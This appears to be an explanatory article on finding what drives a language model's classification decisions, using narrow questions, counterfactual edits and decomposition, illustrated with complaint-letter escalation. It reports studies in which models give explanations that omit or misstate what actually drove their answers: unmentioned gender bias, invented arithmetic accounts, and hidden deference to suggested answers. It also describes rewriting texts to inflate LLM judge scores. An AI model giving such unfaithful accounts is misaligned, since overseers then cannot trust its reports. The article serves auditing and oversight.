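# Using narrow questions and required explanations to find what drives a language model's classification decisions

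## What asking a model for its reasons can and cannot show

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many organisations now use these models as classifiers, which assign each item in a collection to one of a few classes. Older classifiers learn from labelled examples. In content moderation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people usually sort thousands of messages into safe and unsafe, and a program infers the boundary from the similarities within each group without receiving the written policy behind the sorting. With a language model, the operator puts the policy or question in the prompt (the text the model receives), adds the item and reads the label from the reply. Social scientists also use this method to code texts because it requires no programming skills and at most a handful of examples,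 according to *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025).

Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide to sorting customer-support messages with the company's Claude models, contains a typical prompt. The prompt includes the customer's message, several worked examples and three permitted labels: support, feedback and complaints; order tracking; and refunds and exchanges. The model must write out its reasoning and then give exactly one label. An operator who only wants the messages sorted can leave out the reasoning, and the model then returns just a word or two.

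That single overall label is the broad decision. The model runs the whole message through billions of computations for every word it writes, and the reply doesn't show which parts of the message affected the label.

Suppose a company uses a language model to label complaint letters "escalate" or "do not escalate", and the model returns only the label. It escalates 80 of 200 letters. The company suspects that four things influence the label: a reported injury, a threat of legal action, a disputed sum over $500, and an abusive tone. It might be glad to find that injuries lead to escalation, but much less glad to find that rude customers reach a senior manager sooner than polite ones with the same grievance. The suspicion about tone has some support, since Anthropic warns in its guide that Claude may respond to a dissatisfied customer's emotion before the underlying problem.

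The totals of 80 and 120 do not show which influences drive the model's labels. If each of the four suspected influences is either present or absent, a letter can show any of 16 combinations, and there are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, ways to assign one of two labels to each combination. Knowing every letter's label narrows the possibilities but may still leave more than one. If most injured customers also write abusively, a model that responds to injury and a model that responds to abuse will label the letters almost identically.

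A factor is a property of the input that, when changed, alters the model's label in at least some cases. Abusive letters might have a high escalation rate only because they tend to report injuries, in which case abuse is not a factor. A legal threat may make no difference to a letter that reports a serious injury, but it is still a factor if it changes the label of a letter that doesn't. A narrow question, such as "Does this letter report an injury?", asks about one possible factor and can be answered from the case itself.

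### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

The easiest way to look for factors is to ask the model. Its reply is called a self-explanation, meaning a model's own statement, in words or numbers, of why it gave an answer. One common form is the chain of thought, step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. A language model writes piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far, so only reasoning written before the label can influence it, though it may not. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chains of thought that take part in the computation from plausible-sounding text that a model writes once its answer is fixed.

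OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content under whatever policy a developer supplies, returns a chain of thought along with its conclusion. According to OpenAI, the developer can review the chain of thought "to understand how the model is reaching its decisions". Reading it gives that understanding only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the decision actually depended on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations of language-processing systems from plausible ones, which readers find convincing whether or not they are faithful.

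An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate component trained on explanations written by people. It learns to produce text that resembles those explanations, but nothing ties that text to the process that produced the decision. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation is possibly the worst outcome in a setting such as a court, where a judge may mistake it for the model's real reasons for a prediction about reoffending.

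Their argument implies that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness. People can judge whether an explanation convinces them, but if they could see how the model reached its decision, they would not need the explanation. The Anthropic guide proposes that raters score the model's explanations from 1 to 5, with a target average of 4 or more. A high average would show that the explanations read well, but not that they are faithful. The same limit applies to a finding that *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* cites from earlier work, that language models often write better explanations than crowd workers do.

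An explanation can also be useful without reflecting how the model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

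There is less agreement on what a faithful explanation must contain. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four requirements. The stated steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing a step with its negation would affect the answer. The conclusion must depend on those steps, and not on something else that the steps only rationalize. The explanation must be complete, which means disclosing every critical cause but not necessarily every computation. Finally, the reasoning must be sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law. The paper softens this last requirement because a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. The requirement is best dropped when investigating a classifier, because the operator of the complaint system would want an accurate report of a bad reason.

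Completeness is the more contested requirement. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation in ordinary language is a compressed account that nobody should expect to list every influence, and that some of what researchers record as unfaithfulness is only omission. That seems fair as a general point, but an omission can still matter to an operator who suspects a specific factor. Suppose an operator suspects that a customer's abusive tone affects the label. If the model correctly cites the customer's injury but leaves out the tone, which also moved the label, its explanation omits what the operator wanted to know. An unstated factor is one that changes the label but does not appear among the reasons in the model's explanation.

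Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness with a judgment of how faithful a kind of explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. Any explanation approximates the process it describes and loses information, so it will fail on some inputs. For the complaint letters, self-explanations could therefore be reliable about injuries and unreliable about tone.

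### Three things a person may mean by "the reason"

Suppose the operator asks why one letter was escalated. They could be asking for the model's stated reason, the properties of the letter that the label depended on, or the computation inside the model that produced the label. People easily confuse these three, and each requires different evidence.

Asking a model for its reasons directly yields only a statement of them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that this statement may not describe how the model decided, because the model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about how the prediction came about. The paper adds that requesting an explanation may itself influence the decision. An operator who reruns the complaint letters with "give your reason" added to the prompt may therefore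 get reasons for a slightly different set of decisions from the 200 already on file.

Other evidence challenges their doubt about access. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that self-explanations help an observer predict a model's answers to similar cases, although a minority of the explanations mislead badly.

To find out what the label depended on, the operator has to change the letter and run the broad prompt again. A counterfactual edit is a changed version of an input that alters one or a few properties and keeps the rest, for instance the same complaint with the insults taken out. No single prompt gives the answer, but a set of prompts can, and the method needs no access to the model's inner workings. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, work under just that restriction and put the idea in a formula. Let *x* be the original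 input, *C* a property of it with present value *c*, *V′* the set of other values the property could take, and *Y* the model's answer. The effect of the property on that input is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{c' \in V'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here *P(Y | x)* gives the probability of each possible answer to the original input, and *x* with the subscript *c → c′* is the same input with only that property changed. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The formula averages this divergence over the alternative values of the property. It compares probabilities because a language model can return different labels for an identical input on different runs, so a single changed label may be due to chance. For the complaint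 letters, the formula measures how much removing the insults changes the share of runs that end in "escalate". A property is a factor if its effect is above zero for at least some letters, though in practice the effect must be large enough to distinguish from the variation between runs.

Matton and colleagues compare what a model's explanations imply about its decisions with what actually influenced those decisions. The two can differ. For example, GPT-3.5 favoured the woman for a nursing job even after the candidates' genders were swapped, but its explanations never mentioned gender.

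No prompt can reveal the computation inside a model, so researchers need access to the model's internals and special tools to study it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports one small case where researchers did this. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one of which estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it reached 95, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

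The arithmetic case also shows that changing the input may not reveal how a model computes its answer. Editing the numbers would not have exposed the discrepancy, because carrying the 1 and combining two parallel paths give the same sum for every pair on which both work. Only tracing showed which method the model used. But in March 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and their method captured only a fraction of the computation. Tracing two hundred letters this way would not have been feasible.

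This limitation matters less to most operators than it might seem. They can test whether rude customers get preferential treatment by making letters politer and checking whether the labels change, whatever the mechanism is. For that reason, a factor is defined by how changing the input affects the label. However, researchers can test the faithfulness of a self-explanation only indirectly, using stand-ins for a process they cannot observe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these stand-ins rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

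### Replacing a decision and diagnosing one

Narrow questions can serve two purposes, which require quite different evidence. One is replacement, in which the operator stops using the broad decision and the model answers only the narrow questions. A fixed rule then combines the answers into the label. For example, the complaint department's rule might be to escalate any letter that reports an injury or threatens legal action.

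Muric, Delay and Minton (2024), in *Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T)*, built a system of this kind for documents such as medical records. One of their examples is whether a patient speaks English, which the records are unlikely to state outright. They add questions that the records can answer, such as whether the patient has needed an interpreter or has completed consent forms in English. The language model answers each question yes or no, the system codes the answers as numbers, and a conventional classifier trained on labeled documents uses them to make the decision. Concept bottleneck models are similar. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) describes them as combining a neural network that extracts human-readable features with a transparent model that takes those features as input.

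With replacement, the operator knows by construction how the answers determine the decision, provided the combining rule is simple enough to read, but not why the model gave those answers. The complaint rule above does not use tone, yet the model might answer "yes" to the question about legal threats because a letter is hostile, and abuse would then affect the decision indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. In ICE-T, Muric and colleagues keep the original broad question alongside the narrower ones, so the final decision can still rest partly on an overall verdict that nobody has explained.

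In diagnosis, the broad decision stands and the operator wants to know what drove it. The 80 escalations have already happened. Asking the model four narrow questions about each letter produces 800 new answers, but the model may not have used those answers, or the properties they describe, when it labelled the letters. It may correctly detect an abusive tone in a letter but have given that tone no weight, so the operator has to show that a property influenced the labels.

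One part of the demonstration is a surrogate rule, a simple formula or decision tree fitted to predict the model's broad label from its narrow answers. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same label as the model. Wei, Fazli and Zhu take a related approach in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, training a readable substitute model to align with a target language model. Even a rule with high fidelity may not separate the effects of influences that tend to occur together, so counterfactual edits are used to help do this.

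The two uses also need different targets. A replacement rule should match the correct decisions, so building one requires letters that competent people have labelled. A surrogate rule should match the model's decisions, including the wrong ones. If the model escalated a trivial complaint because the customer swore, a surrogate rule that labels the letter "do not escalate" describes the model less accurately than one that labels it "escalate", even though "do not escalate" is the correct decision.

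## Choosing the narrow questions

A surrogate rule uses only the answers to the narrow questions. If the model escalates letters that mention a child, but no question covers children, the rule will either link those escalations to some other property or get those letters wrong. Because the questions limit what the investigation can find, it makes sense to collect candidate factors from several places.

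### Where candidate factors come from

If a written policy exists, it is the place to start, because each condition in it can become a question. Social scientists use a codebook, which defines each category and sets out when to apply it. *xList-Hate* (2026), a method for detecting hate speech, reduces the concept to conditions that most definitions share and turns each into a yes-or-no question. Two of these conditions are necessary for hate speech: the text targets someone for a protected characteristic, and it conveys hostility toward the group that shares that characteristic.

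The policy has to be the one the model received. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a paper on hate-speech moderation, describes several datasets with different criteria. One requires the target to be a vulnerable, marginalized or discriminated-against group, while another accepts any protected group.

Written policies also leave things out. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a codebook for sorting statements about European Council summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or merely describes. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independent coders who worked from the published text reached about 0.43. The text had apparently left out some of the rules the original coders used. A policy also lists only what ought to matter,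 so a complaints policy won't mention swearing even if swearing gets a letter escalated.

Domain experts can supply some of the unwritten rules, and they notice when two candidate factors are the same. In *SCALE* (2025), a system in which language-model agents code texts and revise the codebook, the agents argued for keeping all twelve emotion categories in every round. Human experts eventually dropped two because their meanings overlapped. But experts know how people decide, so they may never think of a property that would affect only a model's decision, such as the length of a letter.

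The model's own free-text reasons are an easy third source. The operator asks the model for a reason on a few dozen letters and lists every factor it mentions. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* warns that such reasoning may be invented or may just conform to the prompt, although a human check of 100 cases about police presence at protests found it reliable apart from some overreaching inferences. At this stage a false reason only adds an unnecessary question. Omissions are more serious, because if the model never mentions gender, as in the nursing example, the operator will not find gender this way.

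The operator can also have a second model read sample inputs and propose factors. *ICE-T* also automates question writing. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), a framework for auditing category systems that language models generate, includes a prompt that requires the model to draft categories strictly from the sample transcripts and give each a definition, the content it covers, the near-miss content it excludes and an example. The model will miss anything rare in the sample. If it sees the letters without their labels, it will also report what customers write about, which may have little to do with what separates the 80 escalated letters from the other 120. If the agents in *SCALE* are typical, a person will have to remove overlaps between the proposed factors.

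### How finely to divide

Hate-speech researchers were dividing broad labels before today's large models. In *TOKEN*, AlKhamissi, Ladhak and colleagues (2022) trained BART, a small language model by current standards, to detect hate speech in social-media posts. One version wrote only the final label. A second first wrote whether the post was offensive and whether it targeted a group, an individual or nobody. A third also named the group. The researchers scored each version by F1, which combines the share of its positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, here from 0 to 100. With 16 training examples, the three versions scored 45.3, 50.8 and 58.9. The advantage disappeared as the training data grew. With 1,024 examples, the label-only version scored 74.0 and the third scored 72.8, a difference that was not significant.

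The intermediate answers also showed that BART judged offensiveness reasonably well from few examples but often failed to tell whether a post targeted a group, so AlKhamissi and colleagues added the question about which group was targeted. When the model also had to write out the implied stereotype in free text, its score with 64 examples fell from 70.9 to 65.5, perhaps because these statements were noisy and too generic. The questions about offensiveness and group targeting were bound to be relevant because the researchers derived the hate-speech label from annotations of both. An operator diagnosing a model has no guarantee that their questions will be relevant to its decisions.

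Later work divides decisions for similar reasons. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* reports that GPT-4 coded texts better when given a simple binary choice than when given many classes, and recommends splitting complex coding tasks into a series of binary ones. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that requires the model to answer yes or no for each policy in turn and to give a final assessment.

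For diagnosis, a factor is worth splitting when its parts might affect the label differently. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) divides hate speech into a target group and a hateful expression, then divides the groups by race, religion, gender, disability and so on. An operator who only wants to know whether group targeting matters to a moderation model can stop at the first division, but one who suspects that the model protects some groups better than others needs the second.

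Splitting the decision into more factors quickly reduces the number of letters available for each combination. With four yes-or-no factors, the company has an average of 12.5 letters for each of the 16 combinations. With eight factors, there are 256 combinations, more than the number of letters. Questions can also be too coarse. "Is this complaint serious?" would probably predict escalation very well, but only because it restates the broad decision.

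### Atomic and holistic judges compared

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey scoring criteria for language models in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. They call a criterion atomic if it is a minimal yes-or-no proposition, and holistic if it yields one overall judgment. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) tested whether breaking a judgment into small claims makes it more accurate. A judge model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

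Zhang compared four designs, each using a single prompt:

- Candidate-side: the judge lists the claims in the candidate answer and checks each against the reference.
- Holistic: the judge applies a rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without listing claims.
- Reference-side: the judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the candidate covers each one.
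- Bidirectional: the judge does both kinds of listing.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite ran all four designs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the candidate-side and holistic ones. Within each comparison, the inputs were identical and the instructions were similarly detailed. Three datasets each supplied 200 questions, with two candidate answers per question. One candidate was always a word-for-word copy of the reference. The other candidate in TruthfulQA was a wrong answer, typically a common misconception. The other candidate contained only half of the benchmark's answers in ASQA, whose questions have several valid readings, and in QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers.

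The percentages of correct labels below are for Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, in that order.

| Design | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate-side | 77.8 / 56.5 / 55.0 | 97.5 / 92.8 / 95.3 | 97.5 / 97.8 / 96.3 |
| Holistic | 85.0 / 72.0 / 69.8 | 99.3 / 99.8 / 99.3 | 97.0 / 96.8 / 93.0 |
| Reference-side | 97.5 / 93.3 / 86.8 | 99.5 / 99.5 / 99.8 | 98.5 / 97.3 / 95.5 |
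| Bidirectional | 90.0 / 80.3 / 75.5 | 98.3 / 98.8 / 99.3 | 98.0 / 98.0 / 96.8 |

On ASQA, every judge was less accurate with the candidate-side design, which lists the candidate's claims, than with the holistic rubric. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was 71.5% with the former and 81.0% with the latter. One question is when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began in 1928, while the candidate gives only the first date. Opus 4.6 found the candidate's claim correct and answered "supported", because the candidate-side design has no step for listing what is missing. With the reference-side design, it noticed the omission. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers with the candidate-side design and 87% with the reference-side one. In a smaller test, Zhang explicitly asked for a completeness check in the candidate-side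 prompt, and the gap remained.

On ASQA, doing both kinds of listing was less accurate than listing the reference alone. It also used 71–74% more tokens (the chunks of text that models process) than the holistic rubric, while the reference-side design used 28–29% more. The candidate-side design also came last on QAMPARI, by smaller margins. On TruthfulQA, the error is a false claim that the candidate makes. The candidate-side design did at least as well as the rubric there for every judge, and significantly better for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6.

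Zhang then labelled 60 of the candidates by hand. The hand labels differed from the constructed ones on nine candidates, all from ASQA, which Zhang accepted as supported because they were correct though incomplete. Every judge did best with the reference-side design and worst with the candidate-side one when scored against the constructed labels, but this order reversed against the hand labels. Opus 4.6, for instance, got 54 right with the candidate-side design, 52 with the holistic one and 50 with the reference-side one. These differences are tiny and come from a single annotator who may have seen the judges' outputs, so they don't show which design people in general would favour. But they do show that the best design depends on what the label means, and Zhang concludes that what a judge decomposes should depend on what the label measures.

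The same choice applies to the complaint letters. A model could list the claims in a letter and assess each one, or it could check the letter for each item on a fixed list of grounds for escalation. Only with the fixed list would the model reliably record that a letter reports no injury. If the broad prompt had told the model to escalate only well-documented complaints, the list would also need questions about missing receipts and dates.

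Zhang's scores measure accuracy, meaning agreement with a label fixed in advance. They do not show which parts of an answer influenced a judge's verdict, so they are not evidence of faithfulness. Zhang also points out that the holistic prompt, which tells a judge not to decompose an answer, constrains what the judge writes but not what it computes.

### Wording a question

Each question should cover one factor. "Is the letter angry and threatening?" could get a yes for swearing, for a threatened lawsuit or for both. It should become two questions, "Does the letter insult the company or its staff?" and "Does the letter mention legal action by the writer?"

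Even then, a model may not distinguish between the two. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models one moderation criterion at a time. One criterion was whether the author had a harmful intention, and another was whether the text contained usable instructions. A user's question about how to kill someone and get away with it shows intention but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both. On texts from real chatbot conversations where the two criteria called for different answers, the models got both right only 6% to 17% of the time. The "right" answers are approximate, because they came from fixed thresholds on content scores assigned by GPT-4.1. On a sample of 200 texts, they matched the majority of five human annotators 84% of the time for intention and 98% for instructions.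 An operator should therefore look for pairs of questions whose answers almost never differ, and read some letters for which the answers should differ.

A question must also be answerable from the text. For example, the model can identify whether a customer's letter reports a physical injury, but not whether the customer was "genuinely hurt". People also have trouble judging motives and matters of degree. In the same sample of 200 texts, pairs of annotators agreed 83% of the time about instructions, but only 71% about intention and 70% about whether offensive wording was prominent enough to count.

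The wording of a narrow question can hint at the expected answer, as in "Isn't this customer threatening to sue?", or give away the broad decision, as in "Does the letter contain a legal threat that justifies escalation?" A neutral version, "Does the letter mention legal action by the writer, or does it not?", names both answers to counter acquiescence bias, which is people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Survey designers often avoid yes-or-no questions for this reason. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rewording questions as yes-or-no ones significantly changed the answers across models, tasks and three languages. Narrow questions are hard to ask in any other format, but the operator can ask a reversed version on some of the letters and compare the answers.

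Some letters will not contain the answer. If a customer demands a refund for a sofa without naming the price, the model has to guess when asked "Is the disputed sum over $500? Answer yes or no." A better question also allows "cannot tell" when the letter asks for money but gives no amount. A leftover category needs its own condition too, as Tai and Li show. A codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan defined "Other" mainly as whatever fitted nowhere else, and Llama 3.3 70B found only 42% of the reports that belonged there. Tai and Li wrote explicit conditions for "Other" and limited "Assassination", which had covered any body found with marks of violence, to cases where the report indicates that someone singled out the victim. On fresh reports, the F1 for "Other" rose from 42.9 to 53.5.

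Finally, questions should not overlap. "Is the letter abusive?" and "Is the letter hostile?" measure nearly the same thing, so a surrogate rule could divide the effect between them arbitrarily. The operator can merge them into one question about insults and swearing. If two questions overlap only slightly, the operator can instead state a boundary, for example that a threat to sue does not count as abuse. Factors that occur together in the letters will still need counterfactual edits to separate their effects.

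The operator should first try the questions on a few letters, using the same model that made the broad decisions. One of Tai and Li's rewordings, based on Gemma 4 31B's errors, raised Gemma's F1 on the targeted category by 4.4 points but lowered Llama's by 2.9. The operator should check the answers against a person's reading of the letter, never against the broad label. If the operator kept adjusting the injury question until it predicted escalation, that question would become a second version of the broad one.

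### The questions for the complaint letters

The company's list should include factors that ought not to affect the model's decisions, since the company would most want to know if they do. The list already includes abusive tone. The company could reasonably add spelling mistakes or the customer's apparent nationality if anyone suspected they had an effect.

The list also needs a decoy, a property that should have no effect. "Does the order number end in an even digit?" works well because about half the letters should get each answer and the digit is unrelated to the complaint. Asking whether the letter names a day of the week would be worse, since people who describe accidents often say when they happened. If the order number later appears to have as large an effect as abuse, the company should not trust its result about abuse. One decoy with no apparent effect is only mild reassurance, and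 several give a better idea of how large an effect chance can produce.

The four main questions need definitions as well as neutral wording. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) points out that a single label such as "protest" can have several written definitions, and so can "abusive". *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses a convenient format, with a short rule for yes, another for no and a note on borderline cases. The version below puts borderline cases under "no" or "cannot tell".

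| Question | Yes | No | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the letter report that someone suffered a physical injury, or does it not? | It describes bodily harm to anyone, however minor. | It mentions no harm, only damage to property, or only a danger that hurt nobody. | It hints at harm without making clear whether anyone suffered an injury ("after what happened to my son"). |
| Does the letter mention legal action by the writer, or does it not? | The writer has sued, will sue or may sue, or has consulted a lawyer about the complaint. | It mentions no such step, or threatens only a bad review or a report to a regulator. | The threat is vague ("I will take this further"). |
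| Does the letter put the sum in dispute above $500, or does it not? | It states an amount over $500, or amounts that add up to more. | It states $500 or less, or disputes no money. | It disputes money but gives too little information to work out the amount. |
| Does the letter insult or swear at the company or its staff, or does it not? | It contains name-calling or swearing aimed at them. | It is polite, or expresses anger or harsh criticism without insults. A threat to sue is not an insult. | The words could be either sarcasm or praise ("your staff are real geniuses"). |

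## Asking the questions together or separately

The company can put all its questions about a letter into one prompt, or it can use separate contexts, asking each narrow question in a new conversation that contains neither the broad question nor the other answers. With the four main questions and the decoy, the 200 letters take 200 model calls using one prompt per letter, or 1,000 using separate contexts.

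Asking the questions in one prompt takes less computation, but it lets the answers influence one another. When the model answers the question about legal action, its "yes" about insults may already be part of the text it is continuing. Human raters have a similar problem, called the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. They tend to let an overall impression influence their ratings of separate qualities.

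Halo can make an irrelevant property look like a factor. Suppose the model escalates exactly the 80 abusive letters, and one letter in five reports an injury, whether or not it is abusive. The model then escalates 16 of the 40 letters that report injuries and 64 of the 160 that don't, which is 40% in both cases. Now suppose the abusive tone also makes the model answer "yes" to the injury question for 16 abusive letters that report no injury. The model escalates 32 of the 56 letters with a "yes" (57%) and 48 of the 144 with a "no" (33%), so injury now seems to matter a good deal. A surrogate rule could still find the real pattern if the answers about abuse were perfect, but they will contain errors too, and the rule may then give some weight to injury.

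Adding the broad question to the same prompt is worse, because a model that has just written "escalate" may then report an injury that makes the label look reasonable. The surrogate rule would then predict the label well partly because the label influenced the answers.

### How much halo there is

Correlated answers do not prove halo, because the qualities being judged can themselves be correlated. Students who argue well often write grammatically, and injured customers have more reason than others to mention a lawyer. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate halo from these real correlations. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam, and gave all five sub-scores, one per competency, in a single call. A statistical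 model then predicted each sub-score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between the prediction errors for different competencies. This measure averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

It is still unclear whether that is more than a trained person would show. The pre-registered comparison used two sets of English essays that trained raters had scored trait by trait. Halo was close to zero for the raters of one set and 0.26 for the raters of the other. The models' average exceeded the pooled human figure by slightly more than Sunkavalli's preset margin. But the models had scored Portuguese essays under a different scoring scheme, so Sunkavalli had them score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters. The models then showed less halo than the human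 raters. Their median was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second.

Sunkavalli doesn't treat the reversal as conclusive either. The human raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model covered only people, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it covered people and language models together, although the human raters were the same. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison because a reviewer objected to the first, and acknowledges that a result in the other direction might not have prompted the same check. Settling the question would take a new pre-registered study in which people and models score the same essays.

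The company doesn't need that answer, since it only needs to know whether separate calls reduce halo. In a further test, six of the cheaper models scored 125 of the ENEM essays with one competency per call. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six models. The test was exploratory and covered one kind of text, but the reduction is large. About half of the halo remained, which is unsurprising because the models still read the whole essay on each call.

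Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, call the same tendency "criteria entanglement". They had a language model rewrite stories to exploit it and counted how often a judge's score rose by at least half a point. This happened for 19% to 38% of the rewritten stories, depending on the judge, compared with 4% to 19% in the baseline without an attack. The effect was weaker on role-play dialogues, where GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 15% to 9%. Li and colleagues think it was weaker because the rubric for dialogues scored each dimension independently. A higher score is only indirect evidence of halo, since it doesn't show that one dimension affected another.

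In another experiment in the same paper, the judges looked for flaws in role-play dialogues that contained up to 20. When a judge assessed all dimensions together, the number of flaws it reported levelled off at about 15, although some dialogues had more. Assessing one dimension at a time removed this ceiling, but the judge then reported one or two flaws even in dialogues that had none.

The complaint letters could show the same side effect, since a prompt that asks only about injury may push the model toward finding one. If the false answers were spread evenly over escalated and other letters, they would do less damage than halo, because they would weaken the apparent effect of a real factor but not create a false one. The operator should still read some of the letters the model answered "yes" for, to see how common such errors are.

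### Factored decomposition

Anthropic researchers had tested isolating sub-questions three years before Sunkavalli's audit, but their aim was to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four collections. HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain questions that need several steps, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

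They compared three ways of getting the model to reason before it answered. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote and answered sub-questions one at a time, all in one context. With factored decomposition, it also used sub-questions but answered each in a separate context.

Factored decomposition has three stages. One of the test questions was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore.

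1. **Decomposition.** The model reads the question and lists sub-questions, here the year in which each band formed. A sub-question may refer to the answer to another one.
2. **Sub-question answering.** Each sub-question that can stand alone goes to the model in a fresh context, without the original question. The answers (1996 and 2004) come back, and the model updates its list by filling in references and dropping or editing sub-questions. These two stages alternate until the model signals that it has enough information.
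3. **Recomposition.** The model receives the original question again, together with all the sub-questions and their answers, and chooses a final answer.

The researchers adapted two of their faithfulness tests from work that Lanham and colleagues also published in 2023. Both tests change the written reasoning to see whether the final answer changes. In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step, starting from no reasoning, and asked for the answer. If the model gives its usual answer after reading only a small part of the reasoning, it probably didn't need the rest. In the corruption test, the researchers used a separate context to have the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite everything after that step. They then replaced the original reasoning with the corrupted version and asked the original question again. They did this for three randomly chosen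 steps in each piece of reasoning. If the answer stays the same despite the mistake, that suggests the model was ignoring its written reasoning.

In the third test, adapted from Turpin and colleagues (2023), the user's message suggested a wrong answer. The researchers measured how far accuracy fell and confirmed that the model's reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. If a model follows the suggestion without mentioning it, its explanation leaves out some or all of the real reasons for its answer.

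| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation score (higher means more reliance on the reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corrupted reasoning (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition did best on every faithfulness test in the table but lowered accuracy by about four points. It was still more accurate than the same model answering directly after a few worked examples (79.7%).

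Decomposition in one context is the most interesting case for the complaint letters because it resembles a single prompt containing all the questions. It lost 29.1 points to the wrong suggestion, more than ordinary chain of thought did and more than the 16.6 points lost by direct answering. Splitting the problem into questions therefore gave no protection while the model could still see the suggestion. The corruption test may help explain this. The model relied on its sub-answers much more than on an ordinary chain of thought, so if the suggestion had already biased them, more of that bias would have carried through to the final answer.

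Radhakrishnan and colleagues rate decomposition in one context as more faithful overall than chain of thought, but only because they give each test equal weight in the average. An operator who cares mainly about hidden influences would rank chain of thought higher.

The evidence that factored decomposition resists bias is also weaker than it looks from the table. In another test, the correct option in every worked example was "A", which might bias the model toward choosing "A". Chain of thought lost 1.2 points and decomposition in one context lost 2.8, while factored decomposition gained 2.1, probably by chance. The researchers concluded that the three methods did not differ significantly on this bias. Factored decomposition lost 9.2 points when an answer was suggested, probably because the model still sees the original question at some stages. At recomposition, for instance, it can ignore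 sub-answers that don't fit the suggestion.

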